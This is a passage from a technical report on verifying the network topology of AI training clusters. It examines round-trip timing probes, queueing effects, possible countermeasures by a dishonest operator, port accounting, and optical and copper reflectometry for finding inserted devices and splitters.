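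In other designs, the network card makes the first choice of path. ServerNews reports that in Meta's Flattened Planar Fabric, each GPU has eight 100-gigabit links to eight different switches, and the card distributes traffic among them. The slower links also lengthen queueing delays, because a 4,096-byte packet takes 328 nanoseconds to leave a 100-gigabit port. A single packet ahead of the probe would delay it about as much as the example device would.

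Spreading probes over several paths makes a device harder to find, even if the queues are empty. Suppose the device is on one of the 32 cables between a leaf and the spines, and probes spread evenly over all of them in both directions. Only about 6 per cent of the probes cross the device, so it adds an average of 19 nanoseconds to a round trip, instead of the 600 it would add if every probe crossed it both ways. Normal differences in cable length add further variation, since a path with 40 metres more fibre takes 196 nanoseconds longer each way.

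In a cluster with one plane, the cable between a node's network card and its leaf switch doesn't have this problem, because every probe to or from that card has to use it.

### Round trips on busy GPU servers

Queues also form inside the servers, before a probe reaches the network. Baydamirli and colleagues measured this by timing 8-byte round trips while up to 64 groups of GPU threads on each server sent other messages through the same network card. The probe shared a software queue with this background traffic in some runs and had its own queue in others.

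The table gives the median round-trip time with 64 groups of threads running in the background. Like the minimal program, the communication libraries UCCL-EP and MSCCL++ pass messages to the server's main processor.

| Program and server | Shared queue | Reserved queue |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL, from the GPU, H200 | 27.3 microseconds | 13.9 microseconds |
| Minimal, through the main processor, H200 | 2,190 | 115 |
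| Minimal, through the main processor, GB200 | 1,401 | 178 |
| UCCL-EP, H200 | 7,570 | 120 |
| MSCCL++, H200 | 50,800 | 825 |

In the NCCL test, the probe shared its queue with only one of the 64 groups. When all 64 shared the probe's queue, the median was 362 microseconds. NVSHMEM's version that goes through the main processor was even more sensitive, and a single background group made its round trips 670 times as long.

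A verifier can't choose the best program from idle measurements alone. The minimal program was the fastest on an idle network, but NCCL from the GPU was much faster under load. Part of the difference comes from the amount of background traffic, which varied between programs. When Baydamirli and colleagues limited the background to about 30 million messages per second for both, NCCL was still faster, with round trips on reserved queues taking 12.9 microseconds, compared with 29.2 for the minimal program.

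Even the best result under load is a poor basis for detecting an inserted device. NCCL took 10.5 microseconds on an idle network, so the background traffic added about 3.4 microseconds despite the reserved queue, more than five times the delay the example device would add. The comparison is rough because the idle and loaded measurements came from different pairs of servers.

These results are weak evidence about busy switches. With reserved queues, NCCL's background traffic reached 73 to 79 million messages per second. The H200 server's 200-gigabit link could carry that many only if they averaged less than about 350 bytes, and if they were as small as the probes, the link was far from full. The probes probably did most of their waiting in the servers. In a real training run, they would also wait in the network's queues.

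### Keeping the smallest delay

Queues can only add delay. If the verifier sends many probes over the same path and keeps the fastest, that probe may have waited in no queue. If so, its time depends only on the cables and equipment, including any inserted device, which delays every probe.

The number of probes depends on how often the queues are empty. A round trip through three switches each way crosses six switch queues. If each is empty with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a probe is clean is *q*⁶. The chance of at least one clean probe among *n* is

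1 − (1 − *q*⁶)^*n*

If *q* is 0.5, one probe in 64 is clean, and about 440 probes give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one. If *q* is 0.1, only one in a million is clean, and the verifier needs about 6.9 million. A round trip between two nodes on the same rail passes through one switch each way and crosses only two queues, which makes a large difference:

| Chance that each queue is empty | Probes needed with two queues | Probes needed with six queues |
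|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | about 440 |
| 0.3 | 74 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1 | about 690 | about 6.9 million |

At one probe every 10 microseconds, sending 440 probes takes 4.4 milliseconds and sending 6.9 million takes 69 seconds. The verifier may not need a probe that avoids all cross traffic. If the threshold is 300 nanoseconds above the baseline, a probe that waited behind three packets in total is only 246 nanoseconds late, so the test still gives the correct result.

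However, the queues in a training cluster are not independent. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* notes that AllReduce produces regular spikes of traffic, and *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* notes more generally that the data streams of a collective operation are causally linked. Suppose all six queues are busy during bursts and empty otherwise, and bursts take up half the time. On average, half the probes are then clean, far more than the one in 64 expected from independent queues. But if the verifier sends all 440 probes within 4.4 milliseconds, one long burst may delay them all. The chance of getting at least one clean probe is then close to 50 per cent, rather than 99.9 per cent.

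In this example, the number of separate occasions matters more than the number of probes. If the network is quiet half the time, ten independent occasions give a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one is quiet. If it is quiet only a tenth of the time, the same chance requires 66 occasions. The verifier should choose the times at random, because training steps repeat regularly and probes sent at fixed intervals could hit the same part of every step.

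Keeping the smallest delay works only if all the probes take the same path. If a device is on one of 32 cables and the probes spread over all of them, the fastest probe will almost certainly be one that avoided the device, and the method will discard the probes that the device delayed. The method also needs accurate timestamps, because the smallest of many noisy readings tends to be one whose error made the delay look much too short. A prover could also create traffic on purpose to keep the queues from ever being empty.

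### Giving probes priority

Switches can keep several queues at each port and send packets from one queue before the others. Cisco recommends this for small acknowledgements, which would otherwise wait behind large data packets. A verifier could request the same priority for probes.

A priority probe normally still has to wait for the packet already leaving the port. At 400 gigabits per second, this takes at most 82 nanoseconds for a 4,096-byte packet, and 41 on average if the port is always busy. Over six queues, the probe waits at most 492 nanoseconds. The example device adds 600, so a probe that is 600 nanoseconds late can't have lost all that time in the declared switches, even if every port was busy. On 100-gigabit links, the six waits can add up to almost 2 microseconds, so a single probe that is 600 nanoseconds late could have lost all that time in the declared switches. The verifier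 would have to send several priority probes and keep the smallest delay.

The limit holds only if no other traffic uses the probes' priority class and flow control doesn't pause that class. Every switch on the path must apply the priority. The probes also need a reserved queue in the server, because priority in the switches doesn't reduce the delays that Baydamirli and colleagues measured. All these settings are on the prover's equipment. If one switch didn't apply the priority, the probes would probably be late and the verifier would suspect a link that the prover had reported truthfully.

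### Pairs of probes with a known spacing

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting a Natural Network Effect for Scalable, Fine-grained Clock Synchronization*, introduced a way to recognise probes that have met a queue. Their system, Huygens, synchronises the clocks of servers in a data centre. It sends probes in pairs, called coded probes, with a known gap between them:

1. The sender transmits two small packets a fixed time apart. *An Accurate And Scalable Clock Sync System* (2019), a set of slides about Huygens, uses a gap of 10 microseconds.
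2. The receiver records when each packet arrives and calculates the gap.
3. If the gap has grown, the second packet probably waited longer than the first. If it has shrunk, the first probably waited longer. The receiver discards the pair in either case.
4. If the gap is almost unchanged, the receiver keeps the pair.

If an inserted device delays both packets equally, the gap between them does not change. The pair passes the test, and the measured time still includes the extra delay, as the verifier wants.

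But two probes can also pass the test if they happen to wait equally long. Suppose a queue is empty half the time and otherwise contains between one and ten packets, with equal probability. If the two probes meet it in independent states, both find it empty in 25 per cent of cases, and both wait behind the same number of packets in 2.5 per cent. About 91 per cent of the accepted pairs are therefore undelayed, compared with 50 per cent of single probes. If the queue is empty only 10 per cent of the time, however, just 11 per cent of the accepted pairs are undelayed, barely more than the 10 per cent of single probes. The test would not detect a steady queue that delays every packet equally. The verifier should therefore look for the smallest delay among the accepted pairs.

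Huygens then uses a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the line that best separates two groups of points. Probes from server A to server B give an upper limit on the difference between their clocks, and probes in the other direction give a lower limit. The line midway between the limits is the estimated clock difference. According to the slides, this method alone was accurate to within 300 to 400 nanoseconds, and noisy timestamps caused errors. Geng and colleagues reduced the error to a few tens of nanoseconds under varying loads by using coded probes and a comparison across many pairs of servers.

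That accuracy would be good enough to find the example device, but Huygens estimates the offset between clocks rather than the length of the round trip. If the device adds 300 nanoseconds in each direction, the distance between the two limits grows by 600 nanoseconds and the line in the middle stays where it was. Huygens would therefore synchronise the clocks correctly and show no sign of the device. A verifier who adapted the method would have to measure the distance between the limits, which is the shortest round trip, and compare it with the time expected for the declared cables and switches. Geng and colleagues showed that software can filter out much of the queueing, but they did not test whether it can detect an inserted switch.

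### Fixing the route

If switches choose paths by hashing, the verifier can keep probes on one path by leaving their five header values unchanged. Changing the source port may move them to another path. In the example cluster, the verifier would have to try about 130 random source ports on average to use each of a leaf's 32 cables to the spines at least once. It would also have to know which source port leads to which cable, and the reply may return by a different route.

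Cisco's switches have a setting called static pinning, which sends all traffic from a given GPU-facing port to one spine-facing port. This fixes which cable the traffic takes from the leaf to the spine, but if eight cables connect the spine to the destination leaf, the verifier must also know which one the spine uses.

Fixing the route of all traffic can greatly reduce bandwidth. In a test by Khashab and colleagues, ordinary Ethernet with fixed paths gave the median pair of GPUs 300 gigabits per second, and some pairs only 25. Spectrum-X, which balances traffic packet by packet, gave at least 377 to almost all pairs. Fixing only the routes of the probes reduces bandwidth much less. Spectrum-X already has to fix the routes of some packets, less than 3 per cent, because they must arrive in order. Probes could belong to this group, provided that the switches report which path they assign to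 it.

InfiniBand's subnet manager can write the whole route into a packet, as it does when it maps the network. These packets are useful for identifying a path but probably not for timing it, because each switch handles them in its management processor, which is much slower than the forwarding hardware.

### Testing in quiet periods

The simplest way to avoid cross traffic is to test while the network is idle. *OptiNIC* (2025) cites studies in which collective operations took 50 to 70 per cent of the running time of distributed AI workloads. If the network is idle for the rest, a training step leaves plenty of time for a test. Khashab and colleagues measured steps of 667 milliseconds for a version of DeepSeek-V3, of which at least 200 milliseconds would be idle. The 3,650 round trips needed to find a 100-nanosecond shift take about 22 milliseconds with the fastest GPU program.

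In practice, the quiet time is split into many short gaps, and operators try to eliminate them by running communication and computation at the same time. Other jobs may also use the same spines. The verifier would need detailed traffic records to find the gaps. Spectrum-X switches can record how much bandwidth each port uses every microsecond, but these records come from the prover's equipment.

Longer quiet periods occur between jobs and during maintenance. Because idle processors run more slowly, the verifier should still warm up the servers before testing, without sending traffic over the links under test.

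Ferrero and colleagues avoid probes by measuring the training transfers themselves. Their prototype, with eight GPUs in two servers, measured throughput with an error below 1.2 per cent and slowed the work by less than 2 per cent. This is a good way to find a failing link, but an inserted switch that forwards at full speed barely affects throughput. A 4-megabyte transfer takes 80 microseconds at 400 gigabits per second, and the example device would add 0.3 microseconds, or about 0.4 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

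### Isolated links and working paths

The verifier can also ask the operator to take one link out of service. The cable stays connected and the ports stay on, but they carry only probes. Cross traffic then can't delay the probes, and their path is known. The remaining errors come from the equipment at the two ends.

How much removing a link disrupts training depends on the link. In a cluster with one plane, removing the cable between a network card and its leaf stops the whole job using it. Cisco notes that a spare connection usually doesn't help, because the software ties each GPU to one network card. In a cluster with four planes, Khashab and colleagues found that a card recovered to 75 per cent of its full speed within 3 milliseconds of losing one link, and that training steps took less than 5 per cent longer. Removing a link between a leaf and a spine is less disruptive. In the example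 cluster, one such link provides about 3 per cent of a leaf's capacity towards the spines, and when Khashab and colleagues briefly disabled one during training on their own cluster, the effect was negligible.

Testing a working path uses very little network capacity. One minimum-size Ethernet packet every 10 microseconds takes up 67 megabits per second, or 0.017 per cent of a 400-gigabit link. The operator's larger burdens are likely to be the reserved queues, the processor core that some probe programs need, and the work of setting up routes and priorities.

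| | One isolated link | A path through a working network |
|---|---|---|
| Queues in the round trip | None | Two to six in the example cluster |
| Path | Known | Known only if the operator fixes it |
| Probes needed | Depends only on the noise at the two ends | From a few to millions, on many separate occasions |
| A long delay points to | This cable or the equipment at its ends | Any cable or switch on the path, a queue or a pause |
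| Main cost to the operator | A stopped job for a node's only link on that card; little for a spine link | Reserved queues, fixed routes and possibly processor cores |

The isolated test also uses fairly little accelerator time if the operator schedules it between jobs. Pausing all 256 accelerators for 10 seconds takes up about 0.7 accelerator-hours, plus the time to stop and restart the work. But the result describes the link only at that time, and someone could insert a device an hour later. Probes on working paths are better suited to detecting such changes because they can run continuously, and they can use the isolated measurements as a baseline.

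## What a dishonest operator could do, and what limits it

The timing tests so far allow for a hidden device but otherwise assume that the prover leaves the measurement alone. A prover who knows how the test works could also interfere with the expected time, the clocks, the traffic or the schedule. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, worked out what a round-trip measurement needs to withstand such interference. They wanted to keep two clocks synchronised while an attacker between them delays or forges signals. They proved that this requires three conditions:

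- The signals in both directions are unpredictable, so the attacker can't forge them.
- No other route between the two clocks is faster than the one in use by more than a set tolerance.
- The party measuring the round trip knows in advance how long it should take, and can measure it, to within the same tolerance.

They also proved that the conditions are sufficient if the remaining errors are negligible compared with the tolerance, but the proof assumes both ends are honest. In a cluster, the prover owns the network card, the switch and anything between them, so a link test needs further assumptions.

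The verifier has one physical advantage, because the prover can always delay an answer but can't make a signal travel faster than light. This is why Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence. A fast answer from leaf 3 puts an upper limit on the total delay of everything on the cable, but a slow answer can have many causes. Passing a well-designed test is therefore stronger evidence than failing it.

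The table lists each assumption, what protects it, and the evidence on how a prover could break it. None of this evidence comes from an AI cluster.

| Assumption of the test | What the defence rests on | Evidence on the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is correct | Physics, once the verifier has measured the cable | An accidental version in an emulated network |
| The rest of the path can't get faster | Physics for the cable, trust for the equipment at its ends | Mathematical proof |
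| The answer comes after the challenge | Protocol design, and trust in the device that holds the key | Mathematical proof |
| The clocks are honest | Trust in the verifier's instruments | Argument only |
| The device is present during the test | Protocol design, or trust in a record of changes | Argument for cables; a working defence for small processors |
| Some probes avoid the queues | Protocol design | Accidental bursts in an emulated network; argument for deliberate traffic |
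| The device is on the path and adds delay | No timing defence | Tests of software relays; argument for faster equipment |

### How much delay the tolerance leaves unexplained

The tolerance also determines how much delay a prover can hide. Narula and Humphreys start from the largest error they can accept and set the alarm threshold slightly below it. A verifier could likewise set the tolerance below the delay of the fastest device that matters. If honest links vary by more than that tolerance, the verifier needs a better measurement, because a wider tolerance would let the device go undetected.

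Random noise does not justify a wide tolerance, because using more probes per test can keep false alarms rare. Testing 512 links every hour for a year takes about 4.5 million tests, which would produce about 450 false alarms at the earlier rate of 1 in 10,000. Increasing the number of probes per test from 3,650 to about 5,450 would reduce this to one false alarm a year while still detecting a 100-nanosecond shift.

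Errors in cable length are harder to deal with, because sending more probes doesn't reduce them. The table shows how much delay remains unexplained if the verifier accepts cables somewhat longer than declared.

| Accepted excess length | Unexplained delay per link, there and back | Total for 512 links | What could fit on one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 9.8 nanoseconds | 5 microseconds | A passive splitter |
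| 5 metres | 49 nanoseconds | 25 microseconds | A passive splitter |
| 10 metres | 98 nanoseconds | 50 microseconds | Also a very fast device that corrects errors (at least 51 nanoseconds) |
| 62 metres | 608 nanoseconds | 311 microseconds | Also the example switch (600 nanoseconds) |

A verifier whose tolerance is wide enough to allow the earlier repair, in which a 30-metre cable replaced a 20-metre one, would therefore also allow a fast device on every link. It would be safer to require the prover to report the new cable's length and then adjust the baseline.

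If the verifier tests a whole path at once, the prover can combine the unexplained delay of several links to hide one slow device. A path between rails crosses four cables, so a 10-metre allowance on each would leave 392 nanoseconds in which to hide a single device. Testing each link separately prevents the prover from combining these delays.

### A baseline that already includes the device

The prover could have the device in place when the verifier sets the baseline, or could overstate the length of the cable. *Encryption is Futile* (2018), a paper on attacks against clock synchronisation, describes a similar trick. An attacker can make some messages appear to speed up, but only by first delaying all messages and then delaying those ones less. The prover can therefore use any unnecessary delay that the verifier accepts at the start to hide delay added later.

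The speed of light in fibre limits this reserve. To hide the example switch, the prover would have to overstate the cable's length by 61 metres, and an inspector would easily notice a 20-metre cable declared as 81 metres. Hiding the fastest error-correcting device would require an overstatement of only a little over 5 metres, which could pass for a coil of spare cable.

The verifier can avoid this by measuring the cable's length and calculating how long light should take to cross it. It can measure the port delays on a reference link that it builds from the same types of equipment and inspects from end to end. Narula and Humphreys discuss an earlier proposal to measure delays when a system starts up and then watch for changes, and note that nobody had proved it sufficient. That method can't reveal a device that was there from the start.

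Learning the baseline from the prover's network, as TopoGuard+ does, carries the same risk. TopoGuard+ limits a new link's delay to the upper quartile of the delays it has already accepted plus three times the interquartile range. Skowyra and colleagues tested it on an emulated network with link delays of 5 milliseconds. Slow responses during controller startup raised the limit sharply before it settled. The system later caught a false link with a delay of 22 milliseconds when the limit was 14. The early rise was accidental, but a prover might produce the same effect by slowing the network while the verifier collects data.

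Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Link Verification in Software-Defined Networks*, later presented an attack on link delays that can bypass TopoGuard+. Their replacement for TopoGuard+ learns from the delays of both normal and fabricated links. In simulation, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of normal links, or at most about one per round of 512. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of fabricated links found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 70 per cent, which is too low for a verifier who needs to find a single bad link.

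### Delay saved elsewhere on the path

The prover could shorten the rest of the path to make up for the device's delay. Each metre of fibre removed saves 4.9 nanoseconds in each direction. The whole 20-metre cable accounts for only 196 nanoseconds of the round trip, so no shorter cable could hide the 600 nanoseconds that the example switch adds. A cable about 5 metres shorter could hide a device that adds 51 nanoseconds, if the ports were close enough for it to reach. The verifier should therefore measure the installed cable, or base the limit on the shortest cable that could connect the two ports.

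No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which takes 3.3 nanoseconds per metre. Over 20 metres, a faster medium could therefore save at most about 31 nanoseconds in each direction, or 63 there and back. This is slightly more than the minimum delay of an error-correcting device, so a verifier who wants to rule out such a device by physics alone has to calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum. Alpay and Alpay's location test uses two-thirds of that speed, which they call conservative. Against a prover with a faster route, the safe radius around their nearest measuring point would be 118 kilometres instead of 79.

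The equipment at the ends has no comparable limit. In the experiments by Baydamirli and colleagues, raising the processor clock speed saved 0.67 microseconds, more than the example switch adds. The physical argument therefore applies only to the part of the path between instruments the verifier trusts.

### Answers sent before the challenge arrives

A responder that can predict the challenge could answer it early. Narula and Humphreys show that the signals must be unpredictable in both directions. If attackers can forge the outgoing signal, they can send it ahead of time and delay the reply by the same amount, so the round trip takes as long as expected. If they can forge the reply, they can answer in place of the far end.

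The defence is to send a fresh random challenge and require an answer that depends on it, as distance bounding does. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) notes that designers typically assume one-bit messages and very little computation during the timed step. Ethernet packets are much longer. If the random part comes at the start of a 4,096-byte packet, a responder at 400 gigabits per second has up to 82 nanoseconds to work on the answer before the whole packet arrives. The challenge packet should therefore be short or have the random part at the end.

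No protocol can by itself prevent the prover from sharing the key. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of cheating:

- In mafia fraud, an outsider relays messages between two honest parties.
- In distance fraud, the responder lies about its own distance.
- In terrorist fraud, the responder actively helps an outsider to cheat.

According to the paper, no lightweight protocol at the time resisted both mafia fraud and distance fraud. In a cluster, terrorist fraud may be the bigger problem, because the prover owns both leaf 3 and any device in front of it. If the prover can copy leaf 3's key into the device, the device can answer every challenge correctly and on time. The verifier therefore depends on the chip that stores the key to prevent copying.

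### Clocks and network cards under the prover's control

The prover could make its own equipment report false times. Encryption and integrity checks only stop outsiders from altering timestamps. If the prover controls the clock, the timestamp may be wrong before the card signs it, and no physical law limits how wrong it can be. The verifier therefore has to measure the times with its own equipment.

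If the verifier has an instrument at only one end, the result also depends on how long the responder takes to answer. Narula and Humphreys have both ends agree on a fixed response time. If the agreed time is 5,000 nanoseconds but leaf 3 can answer in 4,400, the prover could use the spare 600 nanoseconds to hide the example switch completely. However, the prover can never hide more delay than the agreed time, because leaf 3 can't answer an unpredictable challenge before receiving it. With an agreed time of 20 nanoseconds, even the fastest error-correcting device would make the answer late. A very short agreed time therefore removes most of the need to trust the responder, although it would probably require a special circuit.

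With trusted instruments at both ends, the answering time no longer matters. But the test then covers only what lies between the instruments, so it would not detect equipment hidden inside the switch's housing.

The verifier's instruments can also be faulty or compromised. Alpay and Alpay used 169 internet measuring points to locate a B200, and one of them reported a round-trip time that was physically impossible for its registered position. They discarded that point because it disagreed with the other 168. Discarding outliers in this way could also protect a cluster test if most of the instruments are independent of the prover.

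### A device present only between tests

The prover could install a device after one test and remove it before the next. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) studies it for malware on small embedded processors. The paper points out that keeping the schedule of checks secret is not enough, because the request for a check can warn the malware, which then erases itself. Taking a link out of service for an isolated test gives the prover a similar warning.

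If the verifier tests at random moments without warning, the earlier formula for random checks of records applies, with the share of time the device is present replacing the share of false records. If the device is present 10 per cent of the time, 29 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The operator might need it for much less time. In the earlier example of two pods that exchange gradients every 5,000 seconds, a 400-gigabit link is busy for only 27 seconds per exchange, or 0.54 per cent of the time, so the verifier would need about 550 random tests of that link for the same chance. Continuous probes leave no such gaps, but they have to cope with cross traffic.

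Inserting or removing a device normally interrupts the light in the fibre. If the device were connected only for the exchanges in this example, the link would go down about 35 times a day, which would be very unusual for a healthy cable. The verifier would still need a record of the interruptions that the prover can't erase.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a similar record for software. A small hardware component stores the time at which the program memory last changed, and the processor includes this time in its signed answer, so the verifier knows how long the program has been unchanged. They proved mathematically that the design meets its security requirements, and it needed little extra hardware. Frequent self-checks, by contrast, could take so much processor time that normal programs could hardly run.

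A port could keep a protected record of lost signals in the same way. This is only an analogy, and a cable is harder to monitor than a processor's memory. The record would show when a signal was lost but not why, so the verifier would have to compare it with the prover's maintenance log.

### Heavy traffic and inconclusive tests

The prover could keep the network so busy that every probe has to wait in a queue. Queues only add delay, so if the baseline is correct, this can't make a link with a device on it look like a link without one. It can only prevent the verifier from getting a clear result.

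The verifier should therefore count a link as verified only after measuring a round trip within the tolerance. Any other result fails to demonstrate compliance, but does not prove a violation. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* similarly points out that distance bounding protocols, strictly speaking, detect unexpected delays rather than relays.

Skowyra and colleagues chose a more lenient rule for network operators. Bursts of delay of up to 12 milliseconds on their 5-millisecond links could have caused false alarms. They accepted this because controllers remove a link only after 10 to 35 seconds without a successful check, so a single failed check has no effect. If a verifier also ignored isolated failures, a dishonest prover could cause them whenever it was useful.

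Limiting the number of inconclusive tests would not be enough either. If 1 per cent of tests on honest links are inconclusive, a round of 512 produces about five, and a prover with one device could hide it among them. The verifier should repeat each inconclusive test on an isolated link, where the prover cannot blame other traffic. If 1 per cent of these repeats are also inconclusive, about one honest link will remain unresolved every 20 rounds.

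For AI verification in general, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. The verifier would then conduct a focused investigation, followed by more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues. Investigations take the prover's time and money, which is a reason to keep ambiguous results rare. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, so that a prover can't combine several ambiguous violations into a serious one.

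The prover could also refuse the test or cut the power, which no measurement can prevent. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Such rules are fair only if an honest prover can easily comply. Pausing all 256 accelerators for ten seconds would use an estimated 0.7 accelerator-hours, as calculated earlier, so easy compliance seems realistic, at least between jobs.

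### Equipment that timing can't detect

The prover could use equipment that adds almost no delay, or place it where no probe goes. *Detecting link fabrication attacks in software-defined networks* (2017) shows that detection gets harder as relays get faster. Its system compares each new link's delays with a baseline during a trial period. A few samples were enough to find relays that ran as ordinary programs, because they added so much delay, but relays inside the operating system's kernel required many more. Skowyra and colleagues excluded purely hardware-based relays from their study.

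More probes can make the delay detectable only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the cable's length, and with a passive splitter it usually isn't.

A device off the tested path adds no delay to the probes. If a cable ran from a storage port on node 7 to the next hall, all 512 declared links could still pass the timing test. The verifier has to check the ports to find that cable, and measure the light in the fibre to find a splitter.

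## Inspection, optical measurement and sealed enclosures

Timing tests do not detect an undeclared cable in a storage port or a passive splitter in a fibre, but both leave physical evidence, because the cable occupies a port and the splitter takes light out of the fibre. Finding this evidence requires access to the machine room, which makes these checks more intrusive than most of the tests described so far.

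### Accounting for every port

Port accounting works like a stocktake. The verifier lists every port on every declared device and confirms that each one either holds the end of a declared cable or is empty and sealed. The list should come from the manufacturers' drawings and from looking at the machines, because the prover's own list could leave out a port. The totals have to satisfy

ports = 2 × declared links + sealed ports

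In the 256-accelerator example, the 512 cables fill all 1,024 ports of the training network, 768 of them on switches. Cankaya notes that newer clusters can use switches with twice as many ports. The same 512 links would then leave 768 switch ports empty, and the verifier would have to check a seal on each.

The 568 cables in the user, storage and management networks add 1,136 ends, if none branch. At an assumed 30 seconds per end, one inspector would need 18 hours to check all 2,160. Nodes also have USB sockets and expansion slots. A network card in a free slot would create a new port, so the slots have to be on the list too.

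A cable in every declared port doesn't prove that the links are direct. If the prover inserts a switch between node 7 and leaf 3, all 1,024 declared ports still hold a cable. But the switch needs two cables where the declaration has one, so there are 513 cables instead of 512, and two of their 1,026 ends must be plugged into undeclared equipment. The verifier should therefore count the cables as well as the ports, and trace each cable from end to end. In a tray full of identical cables, it is easier to unplug a fibre at one end, shine light into it and see where the light comes out. Tracing also reveals two swapped cables, which leave both totals unchanged.

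The task is easier if the storage, management and training networks use separate switches. Separation leaves fewer paths to check, and Cankaya considers the location of a wire more robust evidence than the addresses in packet headers. He says some data centres separate these networks and others don't.

### Measuring a fibre by its reflections

An optical reflectometer measures a fibre from one end:

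1. The verifier unplugs the fibre from node 7 and connects the reflectometer, which sends a pulse of laser light lasting a few nanoseconds.
2. The glass scatters a tiny part of the pulse back along its whole length. Connectors and open ends usually reflect much more.
3. A detector records how much light returns at each moment.
4. The instrument converts time into distance. Light needs 4.9 nanoseconds per metre in each direction, so a reflection that returns after *t* nanoseconds comes from *t*/9.8 metres away.

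On a direct 20-metre cable, the reflection from the far end returns after 196 nanoseconds. If a switch has been inserted 12 metres along, the fibre ends there and the reflection returns after 118 nanoseconds. The measurement also shows where light is lost, because the light scattered back from beyond that point is weaker.

The length of the pulse limits the resolution. Two reflections overlap if they are closer together than about half the pulse's length in the fibre. This minimum separation is about 1 metre for a 10-nanosecond pulse and 10 centimetres for a 1-nanosecond pulse. Shorter pulses contain less light, so the faint scattering is harder to measure.

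A strong reflection also briefly overloads the detector and leaves a blind zone behind it, typically a few metres long, in which the instrument can't measure loss. If the blind zone is 4 metres, a measurement from node 7 misses the first 4 metres of the cable, and one from leaf 3 misses the last 4. Together they cover a 20-metre cable, except right beside the connectors, but on a 5-metre cable both miss the middle 3 metres. Measuring from both ends therefore works only if the cable is at least twice as long as the blind zone. Another kind of reflectometer gradually changes the colour of its laser instead of sending pulses, and can resolve details smaller than a millimetre over tens of metres.

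A careful prover could put a device between two 20-metre fibres. Measurements from either end would show a single 20-metre fibre. A timing test would reveal the extra length. So would a light source at one end and a light meter at the other, unless the device copied the test light.

One link can also contain many fibres. One common type of 400-gigabit link uses 16, according to Cankaya, and another type uses eight. The 512 links in the example would therefore contain 8,192 or 4,096 fibres, each of which could have its own splitter.

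### How much light a splitter takes

Engineers express loss in decibels. If a fraction *f* of the light passes through a part, the loss is

−10 × log₁₀(*f*)

and the losses of all the parts of a link add up. An ideal splitter that diverts half the light costs the link 3 decibels, and one that diverts 10 per cent costs 0.46. Installing the splitter also costs some light. Cankaya allows up to 0.2 decibels for imperfections in a good splitter and 0.05 for each of the two splices that join it to the fibre.

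| Share of light diverted | Loss with an ideal splitter | Loss including installation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.01 decibels | up to 3.31 |
| 10 per cent | 0.46 | up to 0.76 |
| 5 per cent | 0.22 | up to 0.52 |
| 1 per cent | 0.04 | up to 0.34 |

Connectors cause nearly all the loss on a short link that has not been tampered with. By Cankaya's typical values, 20 metres of single-mode fibre loses 0.008 decibels and each connector loses 0.35 decibels, so a direct link with two connectors loses about 0.71 decibels. A 50 per cent splitter would raise this to about 4 decibels. One common standard for 400-gigabit links allows a total loss of about 3 decibels between transmitter and receiver, so the link would probably fail.

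A 10 per cent splitter is much harder to recognise. It would raise the loss to about 1.47 decibels, but a link with no splitter loses 1.41 if it passes through two patch panels and so has four connectors. Connector losses also vary. TIA-568, a widely used cabling standard, has long allowed up to 0.75 decibels per connector, so two poor but acceptable connectors could lose 0.8 decibels more than two typical ones, slightly more than the splitter takes.

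The light that reaches the receivers varies even more. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which the distribution of the lowest power received in a day had a tail from −3.42 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) to below −8 dBm. That range includes differences between lasers as well as connectors, so it doesn't show how much connectors vary on their own. But it is about ten times the loss of an ideal 10 per cent splitter, so comparing received power across links is a poor way to find a splitter, and the readings also come from the prover's equipment.

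The location of a loss is better evidence of a splitter than the total loss. Fibre without a splitter loses almost no light in the middle of a cable, so a sudden drop of half a decibel there is hard to explain. A prover would therefore probably put the splitter right beside a connector and blame the connector for the loss. The verifier could then have every connector with unusually high loss replaced and inspect the last metre of each cable, which is also the easiest part to see.

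A prover could divert less light, but a receiver must still be able to read it. Cankaya's figures suggest how much light that takes. A typical transmitter sends up to 3 dBm per lane, and a sensitive receiver in a published experiment needed −9.7 dBm, so the splitter would have to divert about 5 per cent. Commercial receivers with a more sensitive kind of detector work down to −12.1 dBm, or about 3 per cent. At twice the signalling rate, the best result he found for the simpler detector was −4.8 dBm. The prover would then have to divert 17 per cent, which weakens the link's signal by about 0.8 decibels before installation losses. Faster links therefore make splitters easier to detect, unless the prover amplifies the diverted light.

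A splitter gives the prover only a one-way copy of the data. A hidden accelerator that took part in training would also need a way to send data back. The prover could send that data through a declared fibre as light of a different colour, using filters at both ends to separate it. This creates an undeclared link without a new cable between the racks. An instrument that measures the spectrum of the light could reveal the link, but only while the second colour is on.

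### Copper cables

Many links within a rack are copper cables at most 3 to 5 metres long. Cankaya explains that an eavesdropper can't passively split the signal in such a cable, because the signal weakens and distorts so much that a chip has to reconstruct it. Current chips that do this add about 60 nanoseconds per pass, so a tap would add about 120 nanoseconds to the round trip, which good hardware timestamps could detect.

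Reflectometry also works on copper cables. The instrument sends a sharp voltage step down the cable and records the echoes, which occur wherever the impedance changes. If someone connects a second, identical cable partway along, the step meets two cables in parallel, which together have half the impedance, and a third of its voltage reflects. A high-resistance probe disturbs the signal less. A 1,000-ohm probe on a 100-ohm cable reflects about 5 per cent of the voltage. Some cables have chips in their connectors that block the test signal, so the verifier can't measure them this way from outside.

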